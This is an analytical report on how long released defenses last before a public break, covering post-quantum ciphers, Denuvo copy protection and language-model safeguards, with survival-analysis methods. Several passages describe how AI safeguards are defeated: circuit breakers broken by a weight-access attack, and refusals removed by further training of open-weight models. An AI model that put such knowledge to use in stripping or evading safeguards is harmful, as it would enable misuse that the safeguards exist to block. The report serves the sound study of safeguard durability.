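# How long released AI safeguards last before they are broken, compared with ciphers, copy protection and image-classifier defenses

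## What counts as a defense, a release and a break

A security defense is a technical measure meant to stop people from doing something, such as reading a private message, copying a game or getting dangerous help from an AI model. Many defenses eventually fail in public, some within days and others after years. The attack in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) broke SIDH, a 2011 encryption method built to withstand quantum computers, after eleven years. Techdirt's *RIP Denuvo* (2017) reported that pirates got past the copy protection on the game *Resident Evil 7* five days after it went on sale. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an AI safeguard that failed a stronger test about seven weeks later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024).

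The longest-lasting of these defenses held for about 800 times as long as the shortest-lived. That gap partly reflects how strong the defenses were, but it also depends on when people start counting and what they count as a break, so comparing the numbers requires consistent definitions.

### The defenses

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Designers of modern ciphers publish the whole method and keep only the key secret, so outsiders can attack the design for years before anyone relies on it. Cryptographers test related schemes in the same open way, including key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a key over a line that others can overhear, and digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. SIDH is a key exchange. Its best-known descendant, SIKE, was a candidate in the US standards agency NIST's contest to choose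 "post-quantum" schemes, which should remain secure against quantum computers.

Copy protection is software added to a game or film so that it works only for paying customers. The defender is in a worse position than a cryptographer because the game has to run on the pirate's machine, so the pirate has a complete working copy to study at leisure. *Resident Evil 7*, for example, carried protection from Denuvo, an Austrian company that sells it to game publishers.

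An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an AI system err. In the classic case, two photographs look the same to a person, but an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) labels one correctly and the other absurdly. Researchers have published many defenses against such inputs, and others have broken many of them with small changes to existing attacks.

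The AI safeguards in this report are those of language models, and how well they hold up depends on who holds the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it does. OpenAI uses the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, run on their own hardware and train further. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through the provider's service. The provider can therefore watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, close accounts, and change the model when something goes wrong. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that such monitoring and access controls do not apply once the weights are public. The only protection left is what the developer built into the weights. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model further,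 and those customers can weaken its safeguards too.

Refusal training is the standard protection of that sort. Developers show the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and reward it for answers that human raters consider safe, until it routinely declines such requests. Zou and colleagues argue that this changes what the model says first but leaves in place the internal states that produce harmful text, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still draw on them.

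Circuit breakers are the main example of a circuit-level safeguard. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, that encodes the text so far. Circuit-breaker training pushes these representations away from their original values on text that evokes harmful processing, and keeps them close to those values on ordinary text so that the model stays useful. This is meant to make the model produce nonsense or a refusal whenever it begins harmful processing, whatever trick the attacker used. The attacker would then have to restore the disrupted processing, which should be harder than getting around a trained tendency to refuse.

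### Starting and stopping the clock

In all these fields, a defense is a published technical measure with a stated or implied claim about what it prevents. A break is a public demonstration that the defense fails to prevent this under the conditions the claim covers. The break interval is the calendar time from the defense's publication or release to its first public break.

A defense's measured lifetime depends on which date counts as its "publication or release". SIDH appeared as a paper in 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its contest on 5 July 2022, and the attack became public on 30 July, when *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022) brought it to the attention of the NIST discussion forum. The lifetime is about eleven years counted from the paper, but 25 days counted from the start of the fourth round. Both figures are correct. The first measures how long the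 idea withstood scrutiny, and the second measures how long NIST's latest endorsement lasted.

With copy protection, it is hard to decide whether the defense is the protection on a single game or the technology behind it. The five-day figure is for one game, *Resident Evil 7*. According to Techdirt, other pirate groups were already breaking Denuvo's product by August 2016, so the technology as a whole had publicly failed at least five months before that game was released. A tally by game will contain many short intervals that trace back to the same weakness, while a tally by technology will contain only one interval. Either method is valid, but mixing them in the same tally would be a mistake.

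Circuit breakers are an easier case. Zou and colleagues shared their code and trained models, and Schwinn and Geisler thanked them because this made outside testing much easier. When researchers publish only a paper, the time before a break includes a period when no outsider could test the actual defense, so a long interval may mean very little.

The end of the interval is just as open to choice. For years before SIDH was broken, cryptographers had worried about the extra information that the two parties to the exchange send each other (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*). In 2021 a group of cryptographers published an attack that used this information against versions of SIDH with lopsided settings. SIKE did not use such settings, so the attack exposed a weakness in related schemes but did not break SIKE itself. Two days after the July 2022 attack appeared, Sutherland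 told an audience, "This is not a theoretical attack." The paper describing the attack came with code that recovered the secret key.

Another drawback of stopping the clock at the first theoretical result is that the result can be wrong. In April 2024, Chen claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, the grid-like structures on which much of post-quantum cryptography is based. The argument had a gap. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts that another researcher, Zhang, proposed replacements for two of its steps in September 2025. Anyone who counted claims as breaks would have listed one in April 2024 and then had to decide whether to keep it.

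The other possible stopping point is widespread use of the break, which is what matters to victims. It is much harder to date, because people who misuse a break have every reason to keep quiet about it. Games are an exception, since the demonstration that the protection has failed is usually the pirated copy itself. A cryptographer who publishes working code shows that a cipher fails even if nobody ever uses the code on a real message, and a researcher can likewise show that an AI safeguard fails without anyone misusing the result.

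So the public demonstration is the most workable stopping point, but it sets only an upper limit on how long the defense held, since somebody may have broken it earlier in private. The SIDH case hints at how close behind others can be. In a note to the published version of *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), Castryck and Decru wrote that they learned, right before posting their result, that another team had begun pursuing related ideas.

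### Calendar time and effort

A break interval measures how long a defense lasted, which can differ by any amount from the work needed to break it. SIDH lasted eleven years, but on the day the attack appeared, its code needed 62 minutes on a single processor core to break SIKE at its lowest official security level. The published version needed about ten minutes. At the highest level, Sutherland reported a running time of about 20 hours in August 2022, and by April 2023 Castryck and Decru reported three and a quarter hours.

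These figures cover only the computation needed to run a finished attack, not the work expert mathematicians did to find it, which nobody logged. The attack's central tool was a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed. In that sense SIDH had the weakness from the start, and it took eleven years for someone to connect the theorem to it. The digital signature scheme Rainbow, which was also broken in 2022 during NIST's contest, shows the same mismatch. *Beyond LWE* puts the average time needed to recover a Rainbow key on a laptop, again at the lowest security level, at 53 hours.

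People who certify physical safes rate them by how long they withstand an attack, regardless of how many years the model has been on the market. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating, which means that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. A rating like this is more useful to a buyer than a break interval would be, because the buyer can arrange for a guard to arrive within 15 minutes.

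AI evaluators often count attempts instead of minutes. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten tries. If each try were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 7 percent per try. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence is generous to the defender. The figure helps measure the effort an attack takes, but it doesn't show how many weeks after release the first attack succeeded.

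Calendar time remains the more practical basis for comparing fields because the public record preserves dates but mostly omits hours of labor. However, a break interval measured this way depends on both how difficult the attack was and how soon someone capable tried it. A defense that nobody has tested can therefore look as strong as one that experts have tried for years to break.

### Failing a claim and never making it

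After *Resident Evil 7* was cracked, Denuvo's marketing director, Thomas Goebl, said the company had always sold its product "as hard to crack, not as uncrackable", according to PCGamesN's *Tyrant Freak* (2017). He added that pirates crack every unprotected game on the day of release, so even a few days of protection had been useful. The company was fairly consistent about this. Its head, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, told PCGamesInsider.biz that uncrackable security does not exist in games and that protection is meant to cover the launch period, when publishers make most of their sales.

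By that standard, Denuvo's technology both succeeded and failed. It protected *Rise of the Tomb Raider* for 193 days, well past the game's launch, so the eventual crack didn't contradict anything Denuvo had promised. *Resident Evil 7* and later *Rime* were each cracked in five days, and in those cases the promise looks weak. Recording all three games only as "cracked" would hide this difference. SIKE clearly failed by the same standard, because its designers had aimed at specific official security levels and the attack defeated all of them. The attack did not affect several other schemes from the same branch of mathematics, some of which Castryck and Decru listed, so the security claims made for those schemes still stood.

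AI developers differ widely in how much they claim for their safeguards. Some promise very little. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, the safety document for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, warned that determined attackers could train the models further to get around their refusals. Someone who does this removes the protection but does not prove OpenAI wrong. Other developers make limited claims. The paper on Representation Noising, a method for making safeguards outlast further training, considers only attackers who retrain the model, not those who edit its weights in other ways. Another type of attack would tell users something important without refuting the paper's claim.

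Circuit breakers are a disputed case because the attack that broke them requires access to the model's weights. Zou and colleagues reported that their models stood up well to an attack of this kind, which they used as a stand-in for the worst case but called unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler improved the attack and succeeded on 100 percent of the harmful requests. They agreed that the scenario is unrealistic for a model that stays with its provider, and said it matters mostly for open models. The result counts as a break of a stated claim because the original paper had reported robustness under those conditions. For someone who used the method only on a hosted model, it would be a warning at most.

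Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should state which attackers and which changes to the model a safeguard is supposed to withstand. They also separate two aims that tend to get blurred in loose claims: keeping ordinary users from accidentally erasing a safeguard while customizing a model, and stopping an adversary who wants to remove it. They call a safeguard "durable" if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. A safeguard might achieve the first aim for years but fail at the second immediately, so a break interval is hard to interpret without knowing which aim it refers to.

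### Why the interval matters most for open weights

When someone breaks a safeguard on a hosted model, the provider can repair it, and users get the repaired version whether they want it or not. According to OpenAI's card, the company can neither add protections to its open models nor withdraw access once they are released. A developer can publish a better version, but the copies people already have stay the same. In October 2024 the developers of TAR, another safeguard intended to survive tampering, found that the training data for their first release was contaminated and published a second. Qi and colleagues, who had already finished testing the first, reported results for both.

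Suppose, as an invented example, that a model remains useful to a malicious user for 36 months, until better ones make it obsolete, and that its safeguard breaks after two. If the model is hosted, the exposure lasts only until the provider fixes the problem, say a week, but if the weights are public, it lasts the remaining 34 months. Doubling the safeguard's life to four months would only reduce the public model's exposure to 32 months.

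A game publisher cannot recall a cracked copy either, but most of the value it wanted to protect is gone within weeks of launch anyway. A model's capacity to help with something harmful does not fade that quickly. Open-weight models also trailed the best hosted models by less than a year in November 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report.

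## Estimating survival from incomplete records

A defense has a break interval only once someone has broken it. If a safeguard was released eight months ago and still holds, the record shows only that it has lasted at least eight months. Leaving such cases out underestimates how long defenses last, while counting them as permanent successes overestimates it. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and their methods also work for defenses.

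### Survival and hazard

The survival curve, written S(t), gives the share of defenses still unbroken at age t. It starts at 1 on the day of release and never rises. If age is measured in months, S(6) = 0.4 means that 40 percent of defenses last longer than six months.

The hazard is the rate at which attackers break the defenses that are still unbroken. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, describe it as the event rate for an individual who has survived to time t. Suppose 100 defenses come out together, and attackers break 50 in the first month and 25 in the second. The number of breaks halved, but the hazard stayed the same, because attackers broke half of the remaining defenses each month.

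When the hazard has a constant value λ, the survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With a hazard of 0.1 per month, 55 percent of defenses survive six months, 30 percent survive a year and 9 percent survive two years. Half of them are gone after 6.9 months. Under a constant hazard a defense's age is no guide to its prospects: one that has lasted two years is exactly as likely to fail next month as one released yesterday.

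If the hazard falls with age, the survival curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Clark and colleagues show this in the records of 825 women with ovarian cancer. About a third died within a year of diagnosis, and an estimated 29 percent were alive after five years. If deaths had continued at the first-year rate, about 13 percent would have been alive by then.

The hazard, meaning the rate at which surviving defenses break, can fall across a group even if no single defense gets stronger. Suppose half of all new defenses are flimsy, with a 50 percent chance of breaking each month, and the other half are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance. In the first month, 26 percent of the group breaks. By the seventh month, almost all the flimsy ones are gone, so the monthly rate is about 3 percent. Surviving the early months is therefore evidence that a defense is sturdy.

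Machine-learning researchers already use these tools, but to measure much shorter periods. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) fitted survival models to classifiers under attack. They defined survival time as the time until an attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer, and reported that this typically takes seconds. Larger models lasted slightly longer, mainly because they take longer to run, which also slows the attacker. This method measures how long one model withstands one known attack, but not how many months pass before somebody invents the attack.

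### Counting the defenses nobody has broken

A defense that is still unbroken when the record ends is a censored case. In an invented example of six defenses, attackers broke three, at ages of 1, 2 and 5 months. The other three were still unbroken when last observed, at 3, 8 and 12 months.

The average of the three known break intervals, 2.7 months, is misleadingly low because it leaves out the two defenses that lasted longest. A record that covers only twelve months also cannot contain a break interval longer than that, so the average would be short even if most defenses lasted ten years. In a young field, where every defense is recent, all the known intervals are bound to be short. Averaging all six ages gives 5.2 months, which is still too low because it treats the three survivors as if they had failed on the day they were last seen.

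*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) set out the method that most researchers now use. To last five months, a defense must survive every stage up to then, so the method estimates the chance of surviving each stage and multiplies those chances together. Each defense counts in the calculation only while it is under observation.

| Age in months | Event | Under observation just before | Share surviving the event | S(t) afterwards |
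|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break | 6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | Break | 5 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Last sighting, unbroken | 4 | no change | 2/3 |
| 5 | Break | 3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 8 | Last sighting, unbroken | 2 | no change | 4/9 |
| 12 | Last sighting, unbroken | 1 | no change | 4/9 |

The defense last seen at three months counts in the first two steps because it survived them. It then leaves the count, so the break at five months is one out of three rather than one out of four. Assuming that it lasted to the end would raise the final value from 4/9 to 1/2. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* describes the same error in medicine, where survival estimates come out too high if researchers assume that patients with short follow-up stayed alive until the end of the study.

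The survival curve first drops below one half at five months, so the estimated median lifetime is five months. That is nearly twice the average lifetime of the broken cases.

Kaplan and Meier give a larger example of what can go wrong. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years; 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. It tests another 1,000 items for only one year, and 750 fail. Discarding the 250 items that were still working when their one-year test ended leaves 15 two-year survivors out of 850, or 1.8 percent, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Their method estimates first-year survival from both groups (280 of 1,100 items) and second-year survival from the smaller group (15 of the 30 items that survived the first year). Multiplying the two shares gives a two-year survival rate of 12.7 percent.

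The method assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. A researcher who assumes a constant hazard can estimate it by dividing the number of breaks by the total time under observation. For the six invented defenses, that gives 3 breaks in 31 months, or about 0.1 per month, and a median lifetime of 7.2 months instead of five. Six cases are far too few to show which approach is better.

The invented record is also too small to estimate the curve precisely. The final value is 44 percent, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the usual 95 percent range runs from about 1 percent to 88 percent. If attackers had broken the fourth defense at eight months, the final value would have halved to about 22 percent. Clark and colleagues warn that the right-hand end of a survival curve is often this uncertain, and suggest it may be sensible to cut the plot off before follow-up ends. The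 invented record is almost no guide to survival past twelve months, where Kaplan and Meier say only that the true value lies between zero and the last estimate.

### Whether a survivor is secure or just not broken yet

People who rely on a cipher for decades need to know whether it has an undiscovered weakness. In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) uses a simple model in which p(M) is the probability that someone publicly breaks a proposed cipher within M months of its appearance. In the notation above, p(M) is 1 − S(M). As M grows, p(M) approaches a limit, p(∞), the share of proposals that someone will eventually break publicly.

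Now suppose that a contest picks a winner at random from the proposals that nobody has publicly broken after 36 months. At that point every proposal belongs to one of three groups. A share p(36) is already broken, a share p(∞) − p(36) is breakable but looks fine, and a share 1 − p(∞) is secure. The winner cannot come from the broken group, so the probability that it is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

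Bernstein illustrates this with made-up numbers. Out of 1,000 proposals, cryptographers publicly break 100 within 36 months and another 10 between 36 and 180 months. The contest winner is then breakable with probability at least 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1 percent, and the true figure could be higher because more breaks may come after 180 months. He asks whether it makes sense for cryptographers to worry about a one in 2<sup>64</sup> chance that a user picks a weak key, while not obviously worrying about a risk above 1 percent that a contest picks a breakable winner.

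*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) found that cryptographers had since broken a quarter of the submissions that survived the first round of NIST's post-quantum contest.

The model assumes that breaks of different proposals are independent, that contest entries are no weaker than other proposals, and that the public eventually finds every attack that a real attacker would find. Bernstein calls the last assumption optimistic. A single p(M) can also hide differences between groups, so he splits the proposals into faster and slower ones. He shows that if the faster ones are more likely to have weaknesses that are discovered late, a contest that picks the fastest survivor takes more risk than one that picks at random. He also suggests letting p depend on the year of the proposal, since designers might be improving, although he sees little sign that early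 breaks are disappearing.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe p(∞), the probability that a defense is eventually broken. In the invented record of six defenses, p(12) is 5/9. If p(∞) is also 5/9, a defense that has survived twelve months is certainly secure, but if p(∞) is 1, it is certainly breakable. The record fits both possibilities equally well. Kaplan and Meier caution against reading a flat curve as permanent survival. If half of a sample dies in one day and the other half is alive after 1,000 days, they say a researcher should report 50 percent survival at 1,000 days and make no claim about survival after that.

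A rival model, from Brown's *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (2021), sets p(∞) to 1. Brown wanted to estimate how much safer it is to encrypt data with several unrelated methods at once. As Bernstein describes the model, every scheme is breakable, and the chance that someone has found the break approaches 100 percent exponentially as people spend more time searching, at a rate specific to each scheme. Bernstein objects that such a model is hard to test, because any broken scheme seems to confirm it and any unbroken one can be explained by too little searching.

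That is a fair objection to the model as a description of the world. As a planning assumption it is less of a problem, since it only makes the planner more careful. Many practical forecasts avoid the dispute altogether because they cover a limited period. The chance that a defense unbroken at age M breaks within the next m months is

(p(M + m) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M))

and every term in it is something that a long enough record can estimate. For the invented defenses, one that is unbroken after two months has a one in three chance of breaking by the fifth.

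### How the public record distorts the estimate

These calculations treat the recorded date of each break as the true one, but private breaks can come well before public ones. MD5 is a 1992 method for condensing a file into a short fingerprint, and cryptographers took 12 years to show publicly that they could produce two files with the same fingerprint. In 2012 it emerged that malware called Flame had been exploiting this weakness since at least 2010, using a variant of the attack that was new to public researchers. According to an analysis that Bernstein cites, it was "not unreasonable to assume" that the work behind Flame came before the best public attack of that type. Because of private breaks like this, the true survival curve lies below the measured one by an unknown amount.

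Untested defenses also raise the estimated survival curve, because the Kaplan-Meier method counts a month in which no one tested a defense the same as a month of expert attack. It would be better to measure survival from the date the first capable outsider begins testing, but few sources give that date.

The method is valid only if censored cases are as likely to fail later as the cases still under observation. This assumption can fail when a defense drops out of the record for a reason related to its strength. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. Similarly, researchers might quietly abandon a defense because they consider it hopeless. If nobody publishes an attack on it, the defense is recorded as a survivor and makes the survival curve too high. Kaplan and Meier assumed that lifetimes are unrelated to when observation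 stops, and wrote that in practice the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

Selective reporting makes survival estimates too low. A successful attack leads to a paper or a news story, but a failed attempt usually doesn't. If researchers publish 40 defenses and others break ten of them, a dataset built from the attack papers will include only the ten that were broken.

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing the list of defenses before looking at what happened to them. In a 2023 study, Bernstein used all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 to limit his freedom to pick cases that would produce an interesting result. He also warned that if a selection process skips publicly broken schemes, none of its choices will be publicly broken at the moment of selection. A list of today's well-known ciphers also undercounts failures, because many broken ciphers have been forgotten.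 The Kaplan-Meier method can include defenses that join the record late, as long as each counts only from its age when it joined. If a researcher picks a cipher because it is still in use after ten years, it adds nothing to the estimate for those ten years.

Survival estimates also need a rule for doubtful cases. Bernstein counted a scheme as unbroken unless published work clearly showed that attacking it took less effort than the contest's minimum. He therefore calls his results "currently-known-failure rates" and cautions that the true rates could be much higher.

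Breaks of related designs tend to happen together. Four of NIST's second-round submissions relied on the same kind of mathematics, and all four were broken at once. Games that share Denuvo's technology also tend to be broken together. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies survival chances, which assumes that breaks happen independently. When they don't, ten broken defenses may carry no more information than three or four would, and the usual error ranges are too narrow.

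### Estimating a rate from a handful of cases

Sometimes the record shows only that attackers broke k out of n defenses within a given period. Estimating the chance of a break as k divided by n works for large groups but is overconfident for small ones. If attackers broke three out of three defenses within a year, the estimate is 100 percent, which implies that no defense can last a year.

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary broken defense and one imaginary survivor:

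estimated rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Three breaks out of three then give an estimated break rate of 80 percent, and none out of three gives 20 percent. The formula comes from treating every rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely at first, then updating on the cases. On the same assumption, three out of three leaves a 95 percent probability that the true rate is above 47 percent. That is strong evidence that breaks are common, but it doesn't show that they are certain.

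Jeffreys's rule adds half a case of each kind instead, which estimates the probability as (k + 0.5) / (n + 1). It gives 87.5 percent for three out of three and 12.5 percent for none out of three. Neither rule is more correct, and the gap between their estimates shows how much the answer depends on the starting assumption.

The gap between the estimates shrinks quickly as cases accumulate. In the contest that chose AES, the current US encryption standard, cryptographers broke 5 of the 15 submissions within twelve months, according to Bernstein. The simple rate is 33 percent, Laplace's rule gives 35 percent and Jeffreys's gives 34 percent. The uncertainty is still wide, with a 90 percent probability under Laplace's assumption that the underlying rate lies between 18 and 55 percent.

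Both rules require all n defenses to have come out early enough for the whole period to have passed. A safeguard released three months ago cannot count as a survivor in a twelve-month rate. It cannot count as a failure either, even if it has already broken, because safeguards of the same age that still hold would be left out. When release dates are spread out, the Kaplan-Meier method makes better use of the record.

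Neither rule corrects for related designs. Suppose attackers have broken five out of eight defenses, but four of the five share a design and fell to the same attack. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a break at 60 percent if each defense counts separately. If the shared design counts only once, there are two breaks out of five, and the estimate drops to 43 percent. The first figure is appropriate for a defense chosen at random from those eight, while the second is a better guide to a new design that has little in common with the four related ones.

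## Ciphers, hash functions and post-quantum schemes

Cryptographic contests supply the best data of any field on how long designs last before they are broken. The organizer publishes every entry at about the same time and invites outsiders to attack, so nobody can leave out the entries that turn out badly. The largest such record comes from NIST's post-quantum contest. In December 2017 NIST posted 69 complete submissions, most of them encryption schemes and the rest digital signatures, and Bernstein worked out what had happened to each by November 2023.

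### The 69 submissions of 2017

NIST required that breaking any submission to the contest take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possible key, which it put at about 2<sup>143</sup> elementary operations. Bernstein counted a submission as broken if published work showed an attack that took less. He judged each submission at the smallest parameters its team had proposed (the sizes that trade speed against strength). He considered only the 2017 version, ignoring later repairs and any flaws they introduced, and he didn't count software bugs as breaks.

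Using the smallest parameters raises the number of failures, and giving unclear cases the benefit of the doubt lowers it.

| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Cryptographers broke 21 submissions during round 1, which ended in January 2019. They broke at least four of these (HILA5, HK17, Lepton and McNie) before the end of 2017, within weeks of publication.

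Most of these breaks were clear-cut. Attackers demonstrated 20 of the 33 on a real computer. They could forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second, recover an Edon-K secret in less than a minute and break DAGS in 20 minutes. One attack on CFPKM ran faster than the legitimate software. The other 13 breaks rest on estimates of how much computation an attack would need, which range from a trivial amount to one barely low enough to count as a break. EMBLEM came closest to passing, missing the minimum by a factor of about 128, and Bernstein allows that a more careful calculation might reverse that verdict. No longer counting it as broken would lower the overall failure rate from 48 to 46 percent.

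None of the 33 breaks used a quantum attack, although the purpose of the contest was to find schemes that resist quantum computers. Bernstein suspects that NIST's rules contributed to this. An attack could beat the minimum security level by using fewer than about 2<sup>64</sup> quantum operations or fewer than about 2<sup>128</sup> ordinary ones, and for almost every submission the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary target. Cryptographers therefore had more reason to work on ordinary attacks. If he is right, the 36 survivors have been tested at length against ordinary computers but much less rigorously against quantum computers.

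The failure rates are far higher than confident cryptographers would expect. If each of the 28 schemes NIST selected for round 2 had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the probability of ten or more failures would be about 1 in 4,000.

### A high early hazard and a low later one

The counts give a rough hazard for each period, if the hazard is treated as constant within it. Round 1 lasted about 13 months, and 48 of the 69 submissions survived it:

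hazard = −ln(48/69) / 13 = 0.363 / 13 ≈ 0.028 per month

Over the next 58 months, from January 2019 to November 2023, 36 of those 48 survived:

hazard = −ln(36/48) / 58 = 0.288 / 58 ≈ 0.005 per month

Attackers broke about 2.8 percent of the remaining submissions per month at first, and about 0.5 percent per month afterwards. Half of a group would be broken in 25 months at the first rate and in nearly 12 years at the second. If the early rate had continued, nine or ten of the 48 would have been unbroken in November 2023 instead of 36.

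The AES contest of the late 1990s had a similar rate of early breaks. Attackers broke five of its 15 submissions in the first year, a rate of 3.4 percent a month, so the two contests give no sign that designers got better at avoiding early breaks in the twenty years between them.

The drop after round 1 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If every break were independent, the 95 percent ranges would be roughly 1.7 to 4.2 percent a month for the first period and 0.25 to 0.9 percent for the second. The breaks were not independent, so the real ranges are wider. The twelve later breaks came from seven separate discoveries. One paper by Bardet and colleagues accounts for four of them (LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC). Apon, Perlner and colleagues broke the two LEDA schemes together, and Bellare, Davis and Günther broke BIG QUAKE and Round2.

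The breaks also came in bursts. Going by the papers Bernstein cites, ten of the twelve date from 2020 and the other two, Rainbow and SIKE, from 2022. During 2020 the hazard was about 2 percent a month, not far below the round 1 rate. A forecaster who used the 0.5 percent average would have overestimated the risk in 2019 and underestimated it in 2020.

The fall does show that a submission still unbroken in January 2019, after a year of public attack, was a much safer choice than one NIST had just posted. The weak designs may simply have broken first, so the fall is not evidence that any submission grew stronger. The attackers' behavior may also have changed. In round 1 they had 69 new targets, some of which took an afternoon to break. Later breaks often needed new mathematics, and some of the discarded submissions probably got little attention. These explanations can all be true, and the counts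 can't separate them.

Schemes that have survived so far may still be broken, even when the average hazard is low. Rainbow was broken after about 50 months in the contest, and SIKE after 55.

### Why expert selection did not lower the failure rate

NIST chose the 28 submissions for round 2 after a year of public analysis, with its own cryptographers to advise it and a stated policy of putting security first. It still kept 10 of the 12 submissions that were later broken, but only 18 of the 36 that held. Bernstein calculates that random selection would have had less than a 1 in 100 chance of doing this badly.

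That figure somewhat overstates the case. It is the joint probability of at least ten failures among the 28 selected and at most twelve among all 48. Given twelve failures in total, a random choice of 28 would include ten or more of them about 4 percent of the time.

It matters more that some of the designs are related. If the four schemes that Bardet and colleagues broke together count as one and the two LEDA schemes as another, NIST selected 24 schemes, of which six were broken, and passed over 20, of which two were broken. A random choice would produce a split at least that lopsided about 19 percent of the time, so there is little evidence that NIST did worse than chance. There is still no evidence that it did better, which should worry anyone who relies on expert selection.

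Bernstein offers two main explanations. The first is that NIST may have cared more about performance than it admitted. Faster schemes may be weaker on average, since designers often gain speed by shrinking the parameters or adding mathematical structure that an attacker can use. There is some support for this explanation. NIST described three of the 20 rejected submissions as too inefficient, and none of those three has been broken. It did not explain the other 17 rejections, so nobody outside the agency can check how much speed counted.

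The other explanation is that the selected schemes get more scrutiny. Cryptographers would rather attack a scheme that might become a standard than one NIST has discarded, so they find more of the weaknesses in the selected group. In that case, the failure rate of the rejected schemes is only 10 percent mostly because cryptographers have neglected them. Bernstein points out that if attacks over the next few years broke six of the 20 rejected schemes and none of the selected ones, the failure rate of all 48 would rise to 37.5 percent, and NIST's selection would look slightly better than the full group instead of worse.

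The evidence is mixed on whether rejected schemes get less attention than selected ones. When Tao, Petzoldt and Ding published an attack on a family of signature schemes, they worked out its performance for GeMSS, which NIST had selected, but not for two rejected relatives. However, the attack applied to those relatives too, and several other rejected schemes received some scrutiny indirectly because a closely related scheme was in round 2. Attention is scarce, though. In December 2025, more than a year into the second round of a later contest, Liu (2025) was still encouraging people on NIST's behalf to attack the candidates, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*.

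Both explanations could be right. If speed is the reason, the selected schemes were weaker than the others, but if the reason is attention, they were about as strong and cryptographers measured them better, which would make the 36 percent figure the more trustworthy of the two.

### Single histories

Some designs lasted much longer than most contest entries. People remember them because they were widely used or failed spectacularly, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate, but they show how late a break can come.

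| Design | Published | First public break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, a cipher | 1977 | 1997, by trying keys | 20 years |
| MD5, a hash function | 1992 | 2004 | 12 years |
| Rainbow, a signature scheme | 2005 | 2022 | 17 years |
| SIDH, a key exchange | 2011 | 2022 | 11 years |
| HAWK, a signature scheme | December 2022 | July 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| AES, a cipher | 1998 | None | More than 28 years |

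Hash functions, such as MD5, make short fingerprints of files. Rainbow was broken 17 years after its original design and a little over four years after its submission to NIST.

Official approval can come shortly before a break. In 2008 eSTREAM, a European project to identify good fast ciphers, included F-FCSR in its final selection, then removed it within months because cryptographers had broken it. The attack on SIKE came 25 days after NIST promoted the scheme to its fourth round. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

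Unlike the others, DES failed mainly because its key was too short. The US government adopted it in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys, and critics objected almost immediately that a rich attacker could try them all. Volunteers who pooled their computers found a DES key that way in 1997, and a purpose-built machine did it in under three days the following year. The cipher's inner workings held up much better than its key length. In his survey of contests, Bernstein adds that DES also processed data in blocks that were too small, and that repeated denials of its weaknesses helped delay stronger ciphers for decades. How long DES lasted mostly reflects how long computing took to get cheap. AES avoids the problem by having at least 2<sup>72</sup> times as many keys.

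AES is the best-known cipher that remains unbroken. Its 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers still attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin remains. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (July 2026) reported an attack on seven rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one. The attack still needs an impractical amount of data and does not work against the full ten rounds.

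Early assessments of AES held that the table lookups in common AES software were not vulnerable to timing attacks, in which an eavesdropper learns about the key from how long the computer takes. Bernstein points out that this was wrong and that the error still causes security problems. A record of ciphers would therefore list AES as unbroken for 28 years even though AES software has failed many times.

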